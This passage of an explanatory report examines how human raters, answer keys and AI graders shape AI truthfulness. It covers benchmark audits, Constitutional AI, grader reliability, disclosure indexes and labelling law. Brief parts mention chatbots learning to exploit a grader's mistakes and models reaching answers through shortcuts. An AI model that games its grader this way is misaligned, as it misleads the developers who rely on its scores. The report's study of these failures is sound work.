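A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. When the researchers read all 56, they found that the grader was wrong about 15. In 13 other cases, the third trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The remaining 28 came from real problems with the questions or the key, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

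This is a good result for paid generalists, and much of it comes from having two people answer independently. But the two trainers often relied on the same source. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and requiring a second website helps only if its information wasn't copied from Wikipedia.

*SimpleQA Verified*, a later paper by Google researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), also found that 119 questions in the original SimpleQA were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A trainer had probably discovered a formula for writing acceptable questions quickly, which the paper attributes to badly designed incentives. The answers may all be correct, but the repetition gives knowledge of Colombian towns more weight in a model's score than users would.

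Haas and colleagues cut the test to 1,000 questions. At one stage they removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources didn't agree closely enough. This is four times OpenAI's estimated error rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, and a model is more likely to be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

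They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites had opted out of certain uses by AI companies. As with Surge's list of permitted websites, a decision about publishers' rights changed which facts were used.

Even the rule for marking numbers affected scores. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The researchers, who work for Google, made these choices, and a Google model came first on their version. It had also come first on OpenAI's original, so the revision doesn't explain its lead.

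SimpleQA's low error rate depends heavily on its choice of questions. OpenAI told the trainers to write only questions with a "single, indisputable answer". The choice of raters therefore matters less partly because the benchmark leaves out subjects on which raters would disagree.

### The hardest exams have the worst keys

As models improve, test designers need harder questions, which fewer people can check. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 such questions, written by outside specialists for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the vendor Scale AI.

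FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, compared the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature and concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

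*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures from the organisers' own checks, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across all subjects. The rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question, so the two audits may differ partly because of how many experts have to object. Scale AI has also offered rewards to people who find major errors in the exam. More developers could do this, since an outsider who knows a narrow field well may notice errors that a hurried reviewer missed.

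Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later ran a larger audit. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Experts revised another 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so these figures don't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

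One revised question was how often a "target" model accepts the words proposed by a "draft" model when the two are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because hardware introduces tiny differences into the calculations. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who had measured the rate on real machines might still prefer the original.

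The revisions raised the accuracy of the seven models with published results by 8 to 12 percentage points without changing their order. Someone who used the exam only to choose the best of these models would have chosen the same one with the faulty key. But Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 2.4 points, so a faulty key could reverse the order of two closer models.

In the humanities and social sciences, the auditors could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers to questions that hadn't passed the first check. They labelled most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong. This is partly because they chose to revise questions only in mathematics and the sciences, where they thought experts could agree on an answer.

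When designers keep only the questions a model finds hard, they raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. A model correctly answers 80% of the other 950, and the designers discard those as too easy, which leaves 190. The model almost never matches a wrong key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240). Developers who discard easy questions from training data would run into the same problem.

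Even mathematics answer keys can be wrong. Zhai and colleagues judged about 37% of the answers invalid for the mathematics questions that hadn't passed the first check. Some problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, have also contained errors. A company that used such a set in training would penalise correct answers wherever the key was wrong.

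### Written principles instead of labels

Many questions have no short answer to put in a key. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced some human labels with a written list of principles. It works in four steps:

1. A model answers prompts that are likely to produce harmful answers. The developer has it criticise each answer in the light of a principle and then rewrite it.
2. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
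3. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI grader picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, together with human comparisons, and uses it for reinforcement learning.

In the original version, the AI grader replaced human raters only in judging harmlessness. People supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, so the choice of raters still mattered.

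The method transfers influence from many raters to the few people who write the principles. In 2022 those writers were Anthropic researchers, although members of the public could also do it. One advantage is that anyone can read a principle and argue with it, which is much harder with 100,000 labels.

A principle such as "prefer the more truthful answer" doesn't help much with factual questions, because the grader still needs information about, for example, whether magnesium tablets help older people sleep. Unless it has access to other sources, that information can only come from its earlier training. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preference data can differ depending on the pretrained model they were built from. Replacing raters with a grader may therefore give more influence to the grader's pretraining data.

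### Rubrics and searches

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, uses rubrics instead of general principles. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign points to each one, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. An AI grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

In an invented example, a user describes chest pain. A physician's rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other medicines, and takes off 8 for a wrong dose of aspirin. An answer that recommends the ambulance but gets the dose wrong scores 2 out of 15, or 13%. If another physician had taken off only 3 points for the dose, the same answer would score 47%. Even if the AI grader applied both rubrics correctly, the score would depend on which physician wrote the rubric.

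SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, checks long answers for factual errors. A language model splits an answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then searches Google and decides whether the results support each claim. Checking claims one at a time avoids one problem with human raters, who tend to judge the answer as a whole and miss a wrong date in the middle.

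But the search engine now chooses the sources. In the magnesium example, the verdict could depend on whether the first results are official health websites or a newer journal review. People also have some influence on those results, because Google uses thousands of human raters to test changes to its search. Checking claims one at a time also can't reveal what an answer leaves out, such as the deadline for a government scheme.

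### Who checks the grader?

Developers usually check an AI grader's verdicts by comparing them with human labels. Lin and colleagues built an early AI grader, GPT-judge, to mark answers to TruthfulQA. They trained it on about 6,900 of their reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had labelled true or false.

TruthfulQA reports that its AI grader, GPT-judge, matched human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers from models it hadn't seen. But the paper's detailed results show only 80% agreement on answers in the style of a blog post. GPT-judge rated 40.5% of these answers true, while human evaluators rated 35.7% true. It had trouble with long answers and tended to misjudge qualified ones. For example, it marked as false an answer that said the danger of swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles. Training with such a grader could discourage the kind of caution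 that a careful rater would reward.

Graders have improved greatly since then, and comparing an answer with a key is much easier than judging it without one. When Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that SimpleQA's grader had marked, they disagreed with only two of the marks. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the same grader mark each answer ten times. They then read the answers whose marks varied most. The grader was often inconsistent when a correct answer included extra information, when a number was approximately right, or when the model hedged.

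AI graders make many more errors on harder judgements. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used an AI auditor to detect cases where a model had reached the right answer to a science problem through a shortcut instead of sound reasoning. Experts with doctorates then labelled 300 of the solutions without seeing the auditor's verdicts. In chemistry, they confirmed only 46% of the shortcuts the auditor had flagged, and found shortcuts in 30% of the solutions it had passed. Correcting for these errors raised the estimated shortcut rate for the three strongest models in chemistry from about 21% to 38%.

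Six chemists supplied the labels for that correction, and each solution was judged by only one of them. If they were unusually strict about what counts as a shortcut, the corrected figure is too high. Whom to trust still matters when the audit is automated, because a few people's judgments now affect the result for thousands of solutions.

Some developers compare AI graders with one another instead. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with each of four other AI judges on 81% to 100% of the cases both had judged for correctness, though each comparison covered at most 60 cases. As with people, agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, because models often share mistakes, as they did on Colombian law. People also checked 384 responses for *Sci-MMR*. Three of the four annotators reviewed each response, and a senior scientist settled every dispute.

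A company that replaces 10,000 raters with a single AI grader reduces its effective number of raters to one, so no other rater can outvote the grader when it is wrong. Training can also make the chatbot better at exploiting the grader's mistakes.

AI models can also help find human errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four leading models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking datasets, and the researchers confirmed the flagged cases by hand. This seems sensible, because it would be impractical for people to check every label. But it will miss errors that the models share with the original raters, because people only recheck the labels that the models flag.

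### When human labels come from a model

Checking an AI grader against human labels works only if the labels are independent of AI. Hindustan Times reports that vendors increasingly have people review answers that an AI has already drafted. Those reviewers may just accept the AI's answers.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York, and chose the themes that applied to each. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of the five had chosen.

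| Measure (New York conversations, GPT-4) | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the human majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when marked against the human labels (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 had produced the same labels in both cases. Its score rose because the humans' labels had moved towards its own. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this shift. The suggestions made workers more confident in their answers but didn't save time.

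The change was large enough to alter a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, the crowd found only 4 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when it had suggestions.

These themes are a matter of interpretation, so the results don't show that suggestions made the labels less accurate. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that people had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers, and specialists might be better at resisting suggestions. But the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment also relied too much on an AI, even though they were judging claims that were either true or false.

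A made-up example shows how raters who copy an AI grader can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader is right about 80% of true-or-false claims and raters are right about 85%, with independent errors. They agree on 71% of claims. If raters copy the grader's verdict on 40% of claims, agreement rises to 83%, while the accuracy of the raters' labels falls only from 85% to 83%. The grader would look much better to the company, although it hadn't changed and the labels had become slightly worse.

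The same effect could have influenced Alibaba's audit of Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors compared the answer key with several models' answers and sometimes used models to suggest revisions. Experts made the final decisions, but if the suggestions swayed them, models' scores could have improved partly because the key had been brought closer to the models' answers.

### Forbidden help and deliberate mistakes

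Raters also use AI without permission. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use it for their tasks, but one told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI while training OpenAI's models and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor said they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

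These raters are hard to catch. Internal guidance Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it's unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work, so they may miss careful cheats and accuse honest people who work fast. Outsiders don't know how many AI-written labels remain in the data. If a contractor asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT replies is better, OpenAI is paying for its own model's opinion instead of a person's.

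Deliberately bad labels do more damage than careless ones. The contractor who told Cox about giving bad labels wanted to sabotage the models' training. Suppose that 80% of honest raters prefer the true answer to a question, which gives it a Bradley–Terry advantage of 1.39. If a tenth of the pool chooses at random, the advantage falls to 1.21. If that tenth always chooses the false answer, the advantage falls to 0.94, about two and a half times as large a drop. If saboteurs made up only 1% of the pool, the advantage would still be 1.34.

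A rater who wants to sabotage training has to know which answer is false to do it reliably. A specialist could therefore do more harm than a layperson, especially on questions that only one specialist labels. An answer key limits this sabotage if two people must independently give the same answer, as SimpleQA's trainers did, but not if only the expert who wrote the key understands the question.

### Which questions still depend on raters?

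The choice of raters now matters very little for arithmetic and for computer programs with thorough tests, because anyone can rerun the check and get the same result. It matters more when the tests are thin, as the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

The claim also holds fairly well for short, settled facts such as birth dates and capital cities. Two ordinary raters with independent sources can write a key that is about 97% right. Their preferences then mainly affect which facts they ask about.

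The argument that answer keys make the choice of raters matter less is much weaker for expert science. Few people can write or check the questions, the audits of Humanity's Last Exam disagreed about how many answers were wrong, and selecting questions for difficulty lets incorrect answer keys accumulate. A company might need fewer raters for this work than it once did for ordinary comparisons, but it should choose them more carefully.

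Grades for long medical or legal answers depend on who writes the rubric and decides how much an omission should lower the score. On the first day of a news story, reliable sources may not have covered it, so an AI grader that searches the web has the same problem as a human fact-checker.

On politically disputed questions, answer keys and AI graders do little to make the choice of raters matter less. If people can't agree on what belongs in the key, developers have to leave the question out or let someone choose the principles and sources. An AI grader can then apply those choices, including any wrong ones, more consistently than a thousand contractors could.

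## What do companies disclose about their raters, and what does the law require?

Outsiders usually know very little about the people who write an AI grader's rubrics and check its verdicts, or about ordinary raters. To judge either group, an outsider would need to know at least:

- how many people there are and how they divide the work
- which vendors supplied them, and how the vendor or the AI company selected them
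- what they know about the subjects they rate, and where they live
- what guidelines they follow
- how often they agree, and what the company does when they don't

The opinion article in the Hindustan Times has a similar list for governments and businesses that buy AI systems. It adds two useful questions: whether reviewers saw a model's suggestion before they judged an answer, and when the company last checked its reference answers against real use.

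### OpenAI in 2022 and 2026

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper covered most of this list, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a seven-page form that EU law requires, covers hardly any of it.

| What an outsider would need | InstructGPT paper (2022) | GPT-5.2 summary (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | About 40 | Not given |
| Division of the work | Not given | Not given |
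| Vendors | Upwork and Scale AI | "Our vendors", unnamed |
| Selection | Four criteria, with cut-off scores | Not given |
| Qualifications | Education of the 19 who answered a survey | "Experienced professionals", for some of the work |
| Location | Mostly the United States or Southeast Asia, without a breakdown | Not given |
| Guidelines | Long extracts | Not given |
| Agreement | About 73% | Not given |
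| Handling of disagreement | One label for most comparisons | Not given |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the InstructGPT paper was written to explain a method to other researchers, while the GPT-5.2 summary is a legal form about training data. OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. But in the card for o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI was no more informative about raters. It said only that the training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

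A blank in the table means that OpenAI hasn't published the information, though it may well keep detailed records of rater agreement and qualifications. Without those records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the raters for GPT-5.2 were better or worse judges of truth than the InstructGPT contractors.

### Six companies in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by academics at Stanford and Princeton, compares how much AI companies publish about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's leading model as of May 2025.

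Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires its training data, and three of those concern people who create or label it. A company gets a point for each of these that it discloses:

- its five largest sources of new human-made data, such as a vendor or an in-house team
- the instructions it gives to those sources
- what the workers earn, which countries at least a quarter of them live in, and what labour protections they have

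The table shows the scores of six well-known developers on all 12 data acquisition indicators. The points are converted from the published percentages.

| Company and model | Points out of 12 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | Google |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | Meta |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | Index researchers |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | Index researchers |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | OpenAI |
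| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | Index researchers |

OpenAI earned its one point by naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for all three indicators about human-made data. xAI scored nothing on any of the 12 indicators, including these three.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires data. It quotes the Claude 4 system card, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources. Anthropic therefore uses outside raters, but the quoted passage does not name the services it hires. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no point for the same indicator. Google said it uses "most of these industry methods" but did not fully list which ones. It did say that its later training data included human preferences.

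The weak scores continue a pattern. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers stayed opaque in the first two editions.

It is harder to say whether companies have become more secretive. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter, so a company could have lost points without withdrawing any information. Companies' willingness to take part is better evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some of that fall is because the researchers contacted more companies in 2025, including some that had never taken part. Anthropic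 was among the companies that submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What a perfect score leaves out

IBM scored 12 out of 12 for data acquisition and 95 out of 100 overall, the highest total in the Index's history. But even a perfect score would not show whether IBM's raters can tell true claims from false ones. None of the three indicators covers the number of raters, their qualifications, how often they agree or what happens when they disagree. The Index wasn't designed to assess label accuracy, and its indicator on workers mainly covers how companies treat them.

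A company can also earn the point for labour practices by saying it doesn't know what they are. This is fair in a measure of openness, because admitting ignorance is a disclosure, but it tells outsiders nothing about the raters. Some of the new information companies gave for the 2024 edition was only that they used no human labour to create training data.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps by asking vendors. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, writes that AI developers rarely disclose whether they do data work in-house or use intermediaries. It cites a business database that lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. Vendors' customer lists aren't reliable. Lambert writes that some vendors have named customers they had never worked for, and said they "didn't know how that happened" when challenged.

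Even an accurate list of vendors would not show whose labels ended up in a model. According to Lambert, a small contract for preference data might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and developers often discard much of the early data because of its quality. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model. To describe the raters who influenced a model, a company would have to count only the labels it kept.

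### Academic papers have the same gaps

Academic researchers have fewer commercial reasons for secrecy about their raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked how well papers describe the people who judged long pieces of machine-written text. They started with 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences between 2023 and 2025, used keywords and three AI models to find relevant ones, and read a sample from 2024 and 2025, of which 284 qualified.

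The researchers looked for 20 pieces of information in each paper. They gave credit for any mention and didn't judge whether it was adequate.

| Information about the human evaluation | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged, such as accuracy | 98% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any information on raters' backgrounds | 71% |
| Guidelines for raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
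| Where the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| How they resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| What they paid | 29% |

More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 items, and none reported them all. Some omissions are legitimate, since researchers who settle every disagreement by discussion may have no reason to publish an agreement rate. Mei and colleagues expected a good study to include about 15 or 16 items. Still, only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement.

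Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Among papers that described raters' backgrounds, 31% had recruited students, and in 13% some of the raters were the paper's own authors. Although these papers disclosed that, an author who hopes that a new method works is not an independent judge of its output.

Reporting may be improving. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement between raters. *LongEval* (2023) found agreement figures in 12 of 44 papers (27%) on summarising long texts. These reviews covered different kinds of papers, so the rise to 46% is only a rough measure of progress. Guidelines also seem to have become more common, since only 9 of the 44 papers reviewed in *LongEval* provided their instructions or showed the screen that raters used.

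Mei and colleagues' own raters, five members of the research team, did not always agree. After three weeks of training, the team tested agreement on five papers. The paper gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another. Either figure is high enough to support the main finding, because the gaps are so large, but differences of a few points between rows of the table may not mean much.

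Most of these papers describe one-off tests of a model's output, so the review doesn't directly measure what companies do in training. A company that spends millions on labels probably monitors agreement between raters more closely than a small academic team does. But the review does show that commercial secrecy isn't the only obstacle to disclosure. Describing raters takes effort and space, and researchers have been able to publish in leading venues without doing it.

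### Open models without open preferences

Some developers release open models, which anyone can download, and a few also release the data they trained them on. If that data includes the raters' choices, an outsider could look for misconceptions and measure agreement without relying on the developer's summary.

In his 2026 textbook, Lambert writes that no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent releases of human preference data for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference datasets. Researchers have published other collections, such as PRISM and MultiPref, so outsiders can study raters in general, but they can't trace a particular answer from a leading model back to the people who preferred it.

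One reason is that many vendors' contracts prohibit customers by default from publishing the data they buy, according to Lambert, and the clause may be in the fine print. A developer that wants to release its labels has to negotiate permission before signing. Many new teams avoid the expense and difficulty by using preferences generated by AI models, which are easier to share but contain no raters' opinions.

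### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Some of the reasons companies gave Wan and colleagues for not taking part in the Index are weak. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

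The risk of manipulation is a better reason for keeping some things secret. If a company published its gold items, raters could memorise the expected answers and pass the checks without reading carefully. People could also game a published list of trusted websites. But a company could publish how often raters pass the gold items without publishing the items, and describe how it chooses sources without listing every site.

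Guidelines can also be valuable trade secrets. Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. A competitor who obtained them could copy years of decisions about what makes a good answer. This argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the number of raters or the countries they live in, which would be of little use to a competitor.

Companies may also worry about lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage developers from being open about training data. Guidelines that tell raters to rely on particular publishers might become evidence in such a case. But the researchers doubt that outside pressures fully explain the lack of openness, because companies in the same industry make such different choices, with IBM disclosing information that OpenAI does not. IBM's example is encouraging but not decisive, since it estimated the cost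 of its Granite 3 8B model at only about $10 million, and companies that spend far more on their models may have more to lose from disclosure.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to publish the labels themselves. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read real conversations, and Cox reports that they sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Publishing these tasks with their labels would put private conversations online.

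Raters also need protection, because someone who marks answers about abortion or a war could face harassment if their name became public. Totals by country or profession wouldn't usually identify anyone, but they might in a very small pool. If only one cardiologist in Norway works on a project, listing "one cardiologist, Norway" could reveal who it is. A company could combine such small groups before publishing.

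### China regulates labelling directly

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have an article specifically about human labelling. Under Article 8, a company that uses people to label data while developing generative AI must:

- write clear, specific and workable labelling rules
- assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy
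- train its labellers, make them more aware of the law, and supervise their work

Article 8 at least partly covers three of Coyne's four groups of decisions: instructions, validation and, through the training requirement, the preparation of raters after selection. It has no rules on who may be a labeller, how many people should judge an item or how to combine their answers.

Whether the requirement to check accuracy promotes truthfulness depends on the labelling rules, which must comply with the rest of the Measures. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content that undermines state power or national unity. It also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. These duties don't conflict when the question is about the boiling point of ethanol, but a labeller who follows the rules faithfully may have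 to mark a truthful answer about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 as unacceptable.

Article 19 lets Chinese regulators require a company to explain its labelling rules and the source, scale and types of its training data. Ordinary users can't demand this information, so the public may not get to see the rules. The regulators' interest may be political as well as technical.

Article 8 is also easiest to apply when a company employs its own labellers. But Chinese developers buy finished datasets from American vendors, who may have written the instructions and recruited the raters. The article doesn't specify how a buyer must check labelling that a vendor has already completed.

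### The EU: labelling procedures for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's most detailed rules on labelling apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams. Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing the data used to train and test these systems, explicitly including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

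These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exams, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Suppose a company trains a system to mark history essays and hires teachers to grade 10,000 examples. Under the Act, the company would have to describe its labelling procedures in the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities. It should also check whether the teachers systematically gave lower marks to pupils who had recently learned the language, and correct any such bias.

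The Act doesn't specify who should do the grading. Its requirement that data be "representative" doesn't extend to the labellers, so a company could collect essays from pupils across Europe and have three teachers from one school mark them all. A regulator might object if this produced errors or discrimination, but there is no general requirement for a varied pool of labellers.

Most questions people ask a general chatbot also fall outside these rules. A false answer about the causes of a war doesn't make a chatbot high-risk. The same model could come under the rules if a company built it into an exam-marking system, but the duties would concern that system and its purpose.

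### The EU: two sentences about people

Makers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, have had separate duties under Article 53 since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they obtained and selected their training data. They must also publish a summary of that data, using a template from the European Commission.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary follows this template. It has separate sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, data from users, and synthetic data, which AI models generate. It has no separate section for data from paid raters. OpenAI covers that data in two sentences under "Other sources of data", where it says that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of professionals who helped create data about real-world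 office work.

The template requires a company that trains on synthetic data to name the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI therefore lists GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family. No equivalent field requires a company to name the vendors whose workers wrote or judged other data, so a reader can't learn which vendors' raters helped to train GPT-5.2.

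Regulators may be able to learn more. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which comes with a form where companies describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. The authorities can request this information, but companies don't have to publish it. An official could ask how many raters worked on a model, though the form sets no standard for who they should be.

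OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the EU on 11 December 2025 and dated the first version of its summary 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's power to fine providers of such models was due to begin. The timing suggests that enforcement matters more than the original deadline. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticises both the template and companies' compliance, but considers the summaries the best available chance to see what the leading models learn from. It also finds that open-source developers are more transparent than the big companies.

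### The US: rules about answers and datasets

US rules address truthfulness more directly but cover labelling less. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. A model should be "truth-seeking", which means giving truthful answers to factual questions, putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It should also be ideologically neutral. Developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

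The order has no rules on raters, who chooses them or what guidelines they follow. It allows vendors to show compliance through documents such as a system prompt, a specification of the model's behaviour or evaluation results. A company could submit a detailed public specification while keeping its raters' instructions private.

The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap. Telling raters to reward one party's position on taxes would probably count as intentional. Hiring a politically one-sided pool by accident might not, even if the model picked up the raters' views and users saw the same slanted answers. An instruction to watch for "woke ideology", like the one xAI gave its tutors, is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it removes partisan judgements or adds them.

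In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, how to apply the principles when they buy models. Agencies should obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a model card or similar description. How much a buyer learns about raters will depend on what the vendor writes. OpenAI's model card for o3 was long and detailed but mentioned raters only as "human trainers".

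California's AB 2013 comes closer to covering the raters' work because it requires transparency about training data. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including those for testing and fine-tuning. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe the types of labels, for example by saying that people marked answers as true or false, or chose the better of two replies. The developer doesn't have to disclose how many people did the labelling, whether they were freelancers, or how often they disagreed.

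The law also requires developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets. A developer that bought a finished dataset could therefore have to name the vendor. It is less clear whether a firm counts as a source if it only recruits people to label the developer's own material. Because the summary is high-level, a developer may also be able to describe its sources in general terms.

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. That argument is more convincing for a full list of datasets, which might show a competitor what to buy, than for a sentence about the types of labels.

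## How should raters be chosen, and by whom?

Laws in China, the EU and the US leave companies largely free to choose their raters. Coyne argues that a good choice depends on whether the raters are meant to extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence that the designers lack, or exercise authority on behalf of the public, a little like a small legislature.

The difference is clearest when raters and designers disagree. If the raters are an extension of the designers, the designers can overrule them, because the aim was to reproduce the designers' view. If the raters are a source of evidence, their disagreement is a reason for the designers to reconsider. If the raters have authority, the designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision, even if they still think it is wrong.

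### What each purpose requires

Raters can give two quite different kinds of evidence. Pharmacists can give evidence about a drug dose, and a cross-section of the public can give evidence about what the public finds offensive. The table separates the two, as Coyne does.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | A random, representative sample |
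| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the model be able to give this answer? |
| How to check the labels | Compare with the designers' labels or with other raters | Compare with other raters | Don't penalise disagreement | Don't penalise disagreement |
| How to combine the labels | One verdict is usually enough | One verdict is usually enough | Keep the percentages | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

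Raters in a representative sample should disagree about as much as the public does. If a company removed everyone who disagreed with its staff, the sample would lose the independence that gave it authority. Coyne therefore considers extension and authority incompatible.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers mainly want to get the facts right. In that case they should choose raters for their knowledge rather than their resemblance to the designers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how a court selects jurors.

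Coyne finds minor conflicts of this kind in the two best-known early projects. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its researchers, but also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if it wanted independent evidence. Anthropic valued its workers' own judgement but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. This may have been unavoidable, but it made their judgement less independent.

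Vague instructions cause a related problem. A rater told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. Raters will guess differently, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why they so often disagree.

He worries most about what he calls responsibility laundering. A company might announce that 500 citizens had decided how its chatbot discusses immigration, even though its own staff wrote the options, screened the citizens and could overrule them. If the chatbot then did harm, the citizens would seem to share the blame for decisions that were mostly the company's. It would be useful to ask such a company what it does when the citizens disagree with its staff.

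### A drug dose and an election

Coyne applies his scheme to the factual question of whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine, and to the politically contested question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer.

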